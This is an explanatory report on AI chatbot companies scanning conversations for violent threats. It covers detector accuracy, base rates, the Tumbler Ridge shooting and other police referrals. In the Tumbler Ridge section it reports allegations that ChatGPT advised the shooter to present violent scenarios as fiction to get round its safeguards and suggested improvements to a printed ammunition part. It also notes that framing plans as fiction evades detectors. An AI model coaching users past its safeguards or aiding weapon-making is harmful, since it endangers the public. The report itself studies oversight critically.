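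They also described a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, he searched his records for people with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the hijackers. More than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

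The list can also support the opposite conclusion. One name in 240 was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million in the general population, so the list was a very good way to decide whom to look at first. Much of that success surely came from hindsight, but the example shows why people who agree about the arithmetic can disagree about whether a search is useful.

In his US Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that even a classifier with 99.9% accuracy would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But he argued that a sensible system would start with a higher-risk group, screen it in several stages, and reserve more intrusive methods for the people who remained at each stage, rather than screen the whole population once and punish everyone it flagged. He said the system could also learn from preparatory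 acts, such as identity theft and acquiring weapons, which are more common than attacks and have their own patterns.

Like Taipale's design, OpenAI's process has stages, but it differs in two ways. It starts with everybody whose messages the software examines, which is a poor starting point. Taipale also relied on links between conspirators to find the terrorists whom an early stage had missed, because investigators who found one could follow his contacts to the others. A lone attacker has no conspirators, so Taipale's defence of staged screening is weakest for the kind of violence that chat scanning is mostly meant to prevent.

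Someone who tells ChatGPT that he will shoot his supervisor on Friday is certainly more likely to attack than the public base rate of one in 900,000. Bayes' rule accounts for this by starting with the base rate and raising it on the evidence of his message. A defender of chat scanning could argue that the public's base rate seems irrelevant to him, because people who describe such plans select themselves into a high-risk group. But starting with a higher base rate because he described a plan, and then raising it again because the detector found the plan, would count the same evidence twice.

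The objection is really about the likelihood ratio. Perhaps explicit plans are so much more common among attackers than among other people that the ratio is enormous. Assume that 300 of the 1,000 attackers type a plan with a target, a weapon and a time. If 300 harmless users do the same, half of the people describing such plans are attackers, but if 30,000 do, only about 1% are. Those 30,000 would be just one in every 30,000 users, and novelists, gamers and people testing the chatbot's limits could easily account for that many.

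Jonas and Harper wrote that false positives would make the results nearly useless, but they conceded an exception for searches narrowed to data already known to contain a high share of real cases. Explicit plans in chat logs might be such data. A company could find out by counting them and checking what their writers later did, though the outcomes for people it had referred would be hard to interpret, since the referral might have changed them. In this example, a search for explicit plans alone would also miss 700 of the 1,000 attackers.

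### How well trained assessors do

For decades, psychiatric services have used structured tools to predict violence. Their results give some idea of how well violence can be predicted when the assessor has a medical file, a criminal record and a person to interview.

Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of 36 risk assessment tools, covering 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. Most of the studies reported only the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs for four tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

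Only nine studies gave the error rates needed for a calculation like the one above. The tools identified between 33% and 80% of the people who became violent, and correctly cleared between 55% and 85% of the others. Predictive values ranged from 30% to 74%, much higher than 8%, because the tools were tested on a higher-risk population. About 12% of such patients are reconvicted of a violent offence within two years, a rate that no group of ordinary chatbot users approaches. Even if one tool combined the best sensitivity and the best specificity in the review, its likelihood ratio would be only about 5. In the worked example, a positive result would raise the estimated probability that a user will attack from one in 900,000 to one in 180,000.

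An earlier meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues found a median positive predictive value of about 41%, according to *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*. More than 90% of the people whom the tools rated low-risk did not become violent, but that figure is high partly because most people in these groups are not violent anyway. In the worked example, a company that rated every user low-risk without reading any chats would be right more than 99.999% of the time.

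The court scores show the same pattern. Pollanen used public data from Broward County, Florida, to calculate a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a widely studied tool that rates defendants. In that data, 17.3% of defendants went on to commit a recorded violent offence, and the tool's high-risk label was right 47% of the time. Pollanen projects that if only 3% did so, the label would be right 12% of the time. The tool would still rank people equally well, so AUC alone is a poor guide to how often a flag is correct.

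A mental health diagnosis does not narrow the search much. According to *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness*, around 5 to 10% of patients with schizophrenia-spectrum and bipolar disorders commit a violent crime within five years of diagnosis. Most of these crimes are nothing like a planned attack on strangers.

A chat detector might perform better than a clinical tool, which mostly counts old facts such as past convictions, because a chat can contain a plan that someone made an hour ago. In the survey of threateners by Almond and colleagues, though, the likelihood ratio for having told a third party works out to only about 4.4. Chat data would need a ratio thousands of times higher to reach the 81,000 that the two stages of the worked example assume.

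### Detectors on simulated messages

Published tests of chat detectors mostly measure whether software can recognise a kind of content, such as a violent statement. None of the tests below followed the writers to find out whether they later hurt anyone.

The best published error rates come from artificial data. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs all but one of them. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, with 100 in each of nine crisis categories, including violence towards others, and 900 that described no crisis. Two clinicians labelled them all. The filter missed nine of the 900 crisis messages, a sensitivity of 99.0%, and wrongly flagged seven of the 900 others, a specificity (the share of harmless messages it correctly cleared) of 99.2%.

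However, the test was easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. The harmless half dealt with appointments, insurance, laboratory results, diet and similar health matters, so the filter never had to distinguish a threat from violent fiction. When Nelson and colleagues tried it on 794 human-written messages from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, sensitivity remained high at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, meaning the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven.

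Nelson and colleagues also projected how the filter would perform if 2% of messages described a crisis. Based on its results on the simulated data, 72% of its flags would be correct, but with its specificity on the NVIDIA data, only about 12% would be. They concluded that even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight. Messages about planned attacks are likely to be far rarer than 2%.

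For comparison, the study also tested a general moderation filter from OpenAI on the simulated messages. It wrongly flagged only one of the 900 harmless messages but missed 523 of the 900 crises. At 2% prevalence, 90% of its flags would be correct, a higher share than Verily's, because predictive value for a rare event depends mostly on avoiding false positives. However, it would miss most people in danger. It is unclear how closely this filter resembles the software that scans ChatGPT.

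A test with 900 harmless messages is also too small to show whether a detector would be safe to use on hundreds of millions of people. One false flag in 900 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 0.6%. At the upper figure, 900 million people sending one message each would produce more than five million false flags. As a rule of thumb, a test with no errors in n attempts rules out only error rates above about 3/n, so a company would need about three million harmless messages with no false flags to be confident that the false-positive rate is below one in a million.

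False flags also accumulate because users send many messages. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, and its mistakes are spread evenly, somebody who sends 100 messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and somebody who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. In practice the mistakes would cluster on people who write about violence a lot, such as crime novelists, so their risk would be higher and most users' risk would be lower. The 0.1% in the worked example is a rate per person per year, so achieving it would require a detector much more precise than any of these tests has demonstrated.

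### Detectors on real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a language model had flagged, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five that had no such content.

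This result shows the base-rate effect on a small scale. The judge correctly cleared 99.2% of the harmless conversations, the same share as Verily's filter on simulated messages, but only 55% of its flags were correct. One in a hundred conversations was a real case, on an app for people seeking psychological help. If the rate were one in 900,000, the judge would raise thousands of false flags for every correct one. Six real cases are also too few to show that the judge rarely misses one, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

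The closest thing to a published test on violence is in the study by Moore and colleagues, which used 391,562 messages from 19 users' conversations with chatbots. A Google language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each category, using the three previous messages as context. For violent thoughts, only scores of 9 or 10 counted. Two researchers read all 133 messages the model flagged and confirmed 82 (62%). For suicidal thoughts they confirmed 69 out of 81 (85%), which suggests that sincere talk of violence is harder to recognise than sincere talk of suicide.

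A company could expect worse results than the study's. The participants had all suffered psychological harm, and delusions appeared throughout their logs, so violent thoughts were probably more common than among ordinary users. The researchers had also revised their instructions to the model many times after comparing its answers with their own. They checked very few of the messages it did not flag, so the number of violent statements it missed is unknown. They recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

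Correctly identifying a message as violent also doesn't establish that its writer will attack anyone. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to be killed, then died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Software that flagged those messages as violent would have been correct, and the case would have been an emergency, but a response focused on protecting OpenAI's staff could have overlooked the danger to the participant.

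More stages do seem to help, as Taipale argued. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper from November, tested detectors for signs of psychological risk in chatbots' replies. Human raters agreed with 66% of the flags from a simple classifier, 88% of those from a language-model judge, and 97% of those the classifier raised and the judge confirmed. Running the classifier first also cut calls to the judge by about 97% on a sample of ordinary conversations. The detectors assessed the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's intentions, and the raters checked only flagged replies, so the figures don't measure what the detectors missed. Still, this is the best recent evidence that a simple first screen followed by a careful second one can remove most false flags when the target is well defined.

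OpenAI's results from May 2026 concern danger that becomes clear only over time. The 52% improvement mentioned earlier was for risks to others that emerged across several conversations. Within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 16% in cases of harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, so detecting violence again appears to be harder. The company published only relative gains, and a 16% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%. It gave no false-positive rate. It did report that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the added safety notes. This suggests the notes didn't make ordinary replies noticeably worse, but it doesn't measure how often a note wrongly described someone as a risk.

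OpenAI also had the notes graded. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because, if human reviewers relied on the notes, a mistake in one could mislead both the software and the reviewer. The human check would then catch fewer of the software's errors than an independent check would.

### Fiction, jokes, coded language and dialect

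Detectors have particular trouble with violent language that isn't meant seriously. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users posted on Reddit. Some models labelled a harmless role-play as physical aggression. The worst performer, a model from Mistral, wrongly flagged 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful. That result is extreme, and people may be more likely to post unusual chats than dull ones. But role-play is a large part of how people use companion chatbots, so a company can't treat it as a rare exception.

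Moore and colleagues describe the same problem. Even after many revisions, their disputed cases included a chatbot's message about blowing up fake worlds for fun with quantum physics. The model and one human rater had classed it as helping with real violence, and two other raters disagreed. A company can reduce such mistakes by telling its software to ignore anything that looks like fiction, but attackers could then easily disguise their messages as fiction, and some real plans start as stories. One participant in the study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

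Jokes and venting raise a different problem, because the words may be sincere in the moment. "I could kill my boss" usually means someone had a bad day. Even the warehouse worker's more detailed message could be only venting. Reading more of his conversation could help a reviewer judge his mood, but not reliably predict what he will do next week, which he may not know himself.

Missed cases often involve indirect language. One user of the app Ash invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not react. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson describes a chatbot that took a remark about wondering about death for a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.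 The article adds that its authors know of no scalable, validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. This is discouraging for violence detection, because suicide detection has been studied far more and suicidal users are much more numerous than users planning attacks.

Test messages rarely capture such habits. Nelson and colleagues included misspellings, texting shorthand and slang, but masked language appeared in fewer than 9% of their crisis messages, and no message was part of a longer conversation. Stamatis and colleagues found that several leading models scored close to 100% on two older safety tests. When nearly every model passes a test, the results can no longer show which models would recognize a private code or a threat that builds up over a month.

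A detector could wrongly flag speakers of some dialects much more often than other users. If the people who label a classifier's training examples don't know a dialect, they may mistake a boast, an insult between friends or a song lyric for a threat, and the classifier will learn to make the same mistake. No published test seems to measure this for detectors of planned violence. Nelson and colleagues used only English messages and did not compare dialects.

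Evidence from criminal justice gives reason to take the risk seriously. In the Broward County data, COMPAS wrongly labelled 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as high-risk for violence. Pollanen offers a partial explanation. If police watch one community more closely, its harmless members collect more arrests and other recorded "risk factors", so a tool that counts these will wrongly flag more of them, even if both communities commit violence at the same rate. Pollanen acknowledges that the Broward County figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

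Something similar could happen with chats if violent-sounding idioms are more common in one group's everyday speech. Suppose the software in the worked example wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless people in that group instead of 0.1%, with the same share of attackers and the same quality of human review. The predictive value of a referral would drop from about 8% to 3%, and harmless members of the group would face three times the risk of a police visit that other harmless users face. Publishing only an overall error rate would hide this difference.

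## Case reports: users who were flagged, and what followed

None of the detector tests followed users long enough to learn whether they hurt anyone. Police, courts and reporters have since reported what happened after companies flagged a handful of real users. Nearly all of these cases became public because people had died or the police had made an arrest, so they are a poor guide to the other users companies flag.

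### Tumbler Ridge: a ban but no referral

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. She had described several scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Peak, a Canadian newsletter citing the Wall Street Journal. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found misuse of the account in "furtherance of violent activities".

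OpenAI's fullest explanation is in a letter of February 26, 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the user's account but did not refer the case because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for referral.

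Some OpenAI employees disagreed. According to the Journal, they read the chats as showing an intent to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian police. The mother of a survivor filed a lawsuit in March 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), she alleges that moderators had identified an imminent risk of serious harm and that leaders declined to act on it.

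The two versions differ on whether staff thought an attack was imminent. If employees were alarmed but saw no sign of an imminent attack, the leaders applied the company's rule as it stood. If the moderators had judged the risk imminent, the leaders overrode the people whose job was to make that judgement. It would also help to know how often the same employees asked for referrals, since anyone who asked often enough would eventually be right by chance.

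After OpenAI closed her ChatGPT account, Van Rootselaar opened a second one, and the company's system for detecting banned users who return missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Dozens of other people were hurt. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a force spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the town. Daily Hive's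 *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026) quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

People on both sides of the scanning debate cite this case. In June 2025 the software flagged the user's account among hundreds of millions, and a person read it and saw enough to ban her. The false negative came at the last step, when OpenAI decided not to tell anyone. The first account is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI needed to scan more, and better evidence that its referral threshold was wrong. The second account points to a different weakness, since a company that bans a user without telling anyone has to rely on recognising her when she comes back.

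The reviewers may even have applied the rule correctly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and few people would call that imminent. Threat assessors expect such delays, because a person can spend months moving towards an attack before choosing a date. A rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people while there is still time for a slow, careful intervention.

### What the police knew, and what a referral could have added

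Both police and health services had records of Van Rootselaar, a troubled teenager, before the attack. In the days after it, the RCMP said that officers had been to the family's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. Police had also seized guns from the home about two years earlier and returned them after the lawful owner asked for them back. That history does not establish that she used those guns in the attack.

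The strongest argument for a referral is that it would have combined what OpenAI and the police each knew. OpenAI's reviewers could see a user writing about gun violence but not the police visits or the seized guns, while the police had those records but not the chats. Many people who never attack anyone fit one of these descriptions, but far fewer fit both. An officer who received the chats in June 2025 could have asked whether there were guns in the house again and, if there were, gone to court.

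However, the police had already intervened more than once, acting on serious information, and the attack still happened. Another report might have led to another visit, but its effect would have had to last from June until February. A referral would have been more likely to help if it had led to ongoing supervision by a threat-assessment team, with her school and doctors involved. A town as small as Tumbler Ridge may not have had ready access to such a team, and changes at OpenAI would not fix a gap in Canadian public services.

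A referral might also have been slow to reach police. O'Leary promised the ministers, at their request, to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. In two later cases, in France and Brazil, the warning reached local police through the FBI.

Besides staying silent or contacting the police, OpenAI could have told the user's parents that it had closed the account. Constantin reported that OpenAI introduced such alerts only in July 2026. An alert in June 2025 would have gone to a parent who presumably knew about the police visits and perhaps about any guns in the house. But OpenAI could have sent it only if the family had linked their accounts, and a teenager who opens a second account to get around a ban is unlikely to link that one.

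Most of the people best placed to judge what a referral would have changed are now parties to a dispute. The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced legal action over OpenAI's failure to notify the police, and has since sued. The province has a financial and political interest in blaming the company, and the company has an equal interest in pointing to everyone else who knew. The RCMP's criminal investigation was still open in December 2026. A fair judgement requires the chats as well as the police and medical records, and must be based on what officers would have done with the chats in June 2025, before anyone knew what would follow.

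### How OpenAI changed its threshold

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria. "Several months ago", she wrote, the company had brought in experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to help refine them. This led to the flexible test, which doesn't require a stated target, means and timing, and which OpenAI repeated in its April policy statement. She added that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

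A change that began several months before late February probably began before the attack on February 10. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, whose account it had already closed. O'Leary did not mention any recheck of earlier bans. That would have been a much smaller job than scanning new conversations, because the users banned for violence were already a tiny, high-risk group. The letter includes commitments to detect repeat offenders better and to review the software's cut-offs regularly, but not to recheck old cases when the rules change.

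The statement that OpenAI "would refer" the account today also calls for some caution. The people making that assessment knew that the user had killed eight people, which makes it hard to reread her messages as a reviewer would have seen them in June. More importantly, a rule loosened in response to a case will always cover that case, and the harm from loosening it depends on how many other people would also be referred to the police.

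OpenAI made about 200 referrals worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or around 70 a month. The flexible criteria have not led it to report thousands of users a month, which is some reassurance to anyone who feared that it would report every angry message after Tumbler Ridge. We can't tell from this total how much the threshold moved, because OpenAI has given no figure for any quarter under the old rule.

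### What has emerged about the chats

Two Mother Jones articles from autumn 2026 describe conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises the first, which reports that the chatbot vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get round its safeguards. The second reports that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements. The first article does not describe its sources, and the second relies on several unnamed ones.

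The reports, if accurate, affect the case for referrals in two ways. A printed ammunition part is a physical step towards an attack, and much stronger evidence than a violent scenario. If she discussed it on the account OpenAI closed in June, the decision not to refer her looks much worse. If she discussed it on the second account, the failure was not noticing that she had returned. The advice about fiction matters because reviewers already struggle to tell stories from plans, and the chatbot was apparently helping a user exploit that difficulty.

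OpenAI disputes the impression these excerpts give. On December 7, 2026, it asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting, arguing among other things that it had no legal duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

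Those numbers are better evidence that the chatbot replied appropriately than that the company monitored the user well. A user whom the model has refused 1,800 times has left an unusually long record, and a count of refusals is one of the easiest signals for a company to collect. It is not clear how the refusals divide between the two accounts, or how many concerned violence. Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in the case, has described the user as someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, and who allegedly asked for violent sexualised fantasies. Some refusals may have had nothing to do with planning an attack.

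OpenAI also said that after updates in the autumn of 2025, Van Rootselaar complained about the model's more cautious answers and wrote that she would use a different AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI cites this to rebut the claim that the updates made violent content easier to get, but it also shows a limit of monitoring by any single company. If she did move to a competitor, that company would have held the most recent evidence of her intentions during the last months before the attack. She may equally have stopped confiding in software altogether, as some attackers seem to go quiet online before they act.

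Outsiders may soon be able to judge the excerpts. On December 3 Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, noting that press coverage had already made many of them public. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most related papers publicly on December 8, but allowed them to redact practical guidance on making weapons and references to third parties. The parties must still propose how much of the complete logs should stay sealed.

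More than three dozen suits are now pending. The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven in April, survivors filed 30 more in one week around the start of September, and British Columbia sued in October. If these cases survive OpenAI's motion, internal messages from June 2025 could come out and show which account of the staff disagreement is right.

### Florida State University: allegation and record

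The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, is often cited alongside Tumbler Ridge in arguments for mandatory reporting, but there is much less public evidence about it. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating ChatGPT's alleged links to the shooting as part of a wider inquiry that also covers child safety and data privacy. In April 2026, eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* called the public record of the case incomplete.

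The claims that the chatbot encouraged the Florida State gunman and that OpenAI could not have known are both positions in a lawsuit. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI acknowledges that it flagged the user, read her messages and considered a referral. Whether the Florida State case belongs in the same category depends on what the gunman typed. If he stated an intention to shoot people, the software or a reviewer missed it. If he asked questions that thousands of harmless people also ask, no reasonable threshold would have flagged him, and the case is about how chatbots should answer rather than whom companies should report.

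### Users whom the companies did report

In April 2026 a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service. The FBI passed the exchange to the French authorities through Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal online content, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. The RAID, an elite French police unit, arrested the man on April 3. Officers searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized against his will directly from police custody.

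Particle News says the FBI detected the exchange but does not explain how the bureau obtained it. The most likely explanation is a referral from OpenAI, which scans its users' chats and has passed other cases abroad through the FBI.

It is hard to say whether this referral was a mistake. He had no gun, no particular victim and, as far as is known, no plan beyond the question. An armed police unit came for him because of something he typed. He may have been a sick man who was never going to hurt anybody, or he may have been starting to move toward violence when the police stopped him, and may have needed the hospital. Because the authorities confined him, nobody can know what he would have done otherwise. The criminal case ended quickly, but he still lost his liberty, which would not show up in a count of convictions.

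Darren Zhou of Florida described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. In his case, police found much more evidence outside the chat, including messages the woman had saved, which confirmed part of the danger. He later received probation for stalking and written threats. Even if he would never have carried out the killing, the referral led police to a woman who was already the victim of a crime.

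The case also fits the research on past attackers, which found that direct threats are more informative between people who have been close. Zhou's messages concerned a former girlfriend whom he was already pursuing in real life. A reviewer at OpenAI could not have known about the texts and calls, but Zhou had named her and described a plan, so the police had someone to question. They had no such person in the Strasbourg case, because the man did not name the intelligence agent.

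OpenAI has publicised a case from Brazil as an example of a successful referral. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the news report that the company linked to. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the farmer, and he spent 54 days in custody. He was released on August 13, 2026 with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

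The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Florida investigators received Zhou's messages in the same form. A company might leave out the replies because the suspected threat is in the user's words, and the chatbot's words may embarrass the company. But a user's messages can mislead when read alone. If the warehouse worker from the first section typed "at nine, when he locks up", it would look like planning unless investigators could see that ChatGPT had just asked him when the villain of his story should strike. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT had calmed him down or encouraged him, which bears on how much of the plan was his.

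Anthropic's known referral, of the Florida woman who told Claude about her violent ideas, is harder to assess. She faced a felony charge after the company reported her in September 2026, but the charge shows only that the authorities thought there were grounds for a case. The referral can't be counted as a success or a false positive until a court decides the case or evidence from outside the chat becomes public.

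The outcome of each referral depended heavily on where the user lived. French prosecutors thought that questions to a chatbot were not enough for a case, while Zhou pleaded guilty to offences that included making written threats. OpenAI sets its own criteria for referring users, but it has no control over what happens after it sends a report. The same kind of report can lead to a hospital stay, 54 days in custody or a criminal record.

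### Over 200 referrals, and the numbers that are missing

The only statistic alongside these few cases comes from OpenAI, which says it made "over 200" referrals between July and September 2026. In the same post, the company wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It supported that claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

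The Brazilian case cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, so he entered it around June 20, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began. He may still be a fair example of the cases the company refers, but nothing is public about what happened in the 200.

OpenAI did not break down its referrals by place or outcome. Rijo notes that it also did not state how many involved a threat to a specific person, or how many conversations it had drawn them from. The company is capable of more precision, since its transparency page gives exact half-yearly counts of government requests for user data, divided by type.

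To judge the system, outsiders would need a figure for every stage of it:

| Stage | What OpenAI gave in October 2026 | What the figure would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the software flagged | No figure | How often the software raises an alarm |
| Flagged conversations that staff read | No figure | How many users lose their privacy, and whether reviewers keep up |
| Accounts closed over violence | No figure | How many people the company considers dangerous but does not report |
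| Referrals | "Over 200" | How often the company involves the police |
| Police findings and actions | Two news reports | How often officers find a weapon, a victim or nothing |
| Reported people who posed no danger | No figure | The false positives |
| Unreported users who later attacked someone | No figure | The false negatives |

The third row, which covers users who were banned but not referred to police, may be the most useful and the easiest to fill. Van Rootselaar was in it. If OpenAI closes 300 accounts a quarter over violence and refers 200 of the users, its threshold for referral is low, and police will contact most of the people it bans for this reason. If it closes 30,000 and still refers 200, then 29,800 users it considered dangerous enough to ban are in the position she was in after June 2025. The two situations would call for different reforms, and nobody outside the company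 knows which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI would find the last two rows hard to complete. Police have no general obligation to tell a company how a case ended, and the company may never learn that someone it banned or cleared has killed a person unless the crime is widely reported. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account because her name was in the news. If a man murders his wife and the case gets no international coverage, he might have left just as clear a chat record, but no one would think to look for it.

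The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has promised to describe how it trains its systems to detect and respond to threats, to give anonymised examples and "relevant data", and to publish a new edition every six months. Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing specific figures, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The company would also choose the anonymised examples, so they would have the same weakness as the cases already in the news.

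### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

The four reported users are too few to show how often referrals are correct, and they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, and all four referrals were correct, the true share of correct referrals could still be as low as about 40%.

News coverage can make referrals look much more accurate than they are. Suppose that 20 of 200 referrals concern people who would have attacked someone. Journalists hear about ten of those 20, because such cases tend to involve weapons, charges and court hearings. They hear about only two of the other 180, because most of those end with a conversation at the person's door. Ten of the twelve cases the public sees are then real threats, so referrals look 83% accurate when the true figure is 10%.

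Publicity could also make referrals look less accurate than they are. Suppose half of the 200 referrals are correct, but the police keep successful interventions quiet to protect victims, and reporters learn of only five. Civil liberties groups bring 20 wrongful referrals to the press. Only a fifth of the public cases would then look justified. Correcting for either distortion requires knowing how likely each kind of case is to become public, which can't be learned from the public cases.

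People who were wrongly reported have reasons not to speak publicly about it. Few would want their neighbours to know that the police had contacted them about a murder fantasy. Some may never find out that a company reported them, because officers can make discreet checks and drop the matter. Those who do find out would have to publish their own worst messages to prove that the messages were harmless.

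Missed attackers are easier to find than successful referrals, at least when the crime is famous. After a massacre, police and lawyers go through the killer's accounts, so almost any relevant conversation will eventually surface. When a referral prevents an attack, there is no massacre to investigate. Tumbler Ridge therefore proves that OpenAI's system can fail to report a future killer, but the case can't be used to estimate whether that happens once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

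### Why an arrest does not prove that a referral prevented an attack

Counting arrests is less objective than it seems, because an arrest is partly a product of the referral. The police act because a company has told them that somebody is dangerous, and they may have little other evidence when they arrive. If the company then cites the arrest as proof that its warning was right, it is using the warning as evidence for itself. The Strasbourg case would count as a success by this measure, although officers found no weapon and prosecutors brought no charge.

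Evidence found afterwards is better because it does not depend on the company's reading of the chat. We would learn a lot about the warehouse worker from a loaded rifle and a map of the supervisor's route home, or from a sister who confirms that he has been writing a crime novel. Zhou's case is the strongest of the four by this measure, but it proves stalking and threats, not that he was about to kill someone. He received probation, which would be a strange sentence if the court believed a killing was imminent, though plea agreements reflect many other factors.

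Saying that a referral prevented an attack assumes that the attack would otherwise have happened. Zhou's former girlfriend might have gone to the police herself. The farmer might have calmed down, or a relative might have stepped in. People do abandon violent plans. The same difficulty applies to the Secret Service's study of disrupted school plots.

A referral that led to an arrest in June can't be called a success in October just because no attack has followed yet. Custody or a hospital stay keeps a person from attacking while it lasts, but he comes out, perhaps with treatment and supervision, or perhaps without a job and with a new grievance. The farmer had been out for less than three months when OpenAI cited his case.

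## The record of earlier monitoring: social media, schools, child-abuse reports and banks

Banks, schools and internet companies were using software to flag worrying behaviour before ChatGPT existed. They have sent the authorities millions of reports, compared with OpenAI's few hundred, and researchers, auditors and journalists have had years to find out what happened to those reports. This record best shows how institutions behave once they start reporting people. It is a weaker guide to how accurate chat scanning would be, because each scheme looks for something different.

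### Facebook's suicide detection

In March 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to find suicidal posts, and in November it started extending the system to most countries outside the European Union. Facebook had previously relied on friends and relatives to report posts that worried them.

Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) explains how the system worked. The company's engineers first tried a list of keywords, but it caught remarks such as "I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself". They then trained classifiers on posts that users had reported, using Facebook reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. One classifier scored the post, another scored the comments underneath, and a further model combined these scores with details such as the time of day. If the combined score was high enough, a trained employee read the post and could show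 its author helpline numbers or suggest contacting a friend. In the most serious cases, Facebook asked local police or other first responders to make a "wellness check", a visit to see whether the person was safe.

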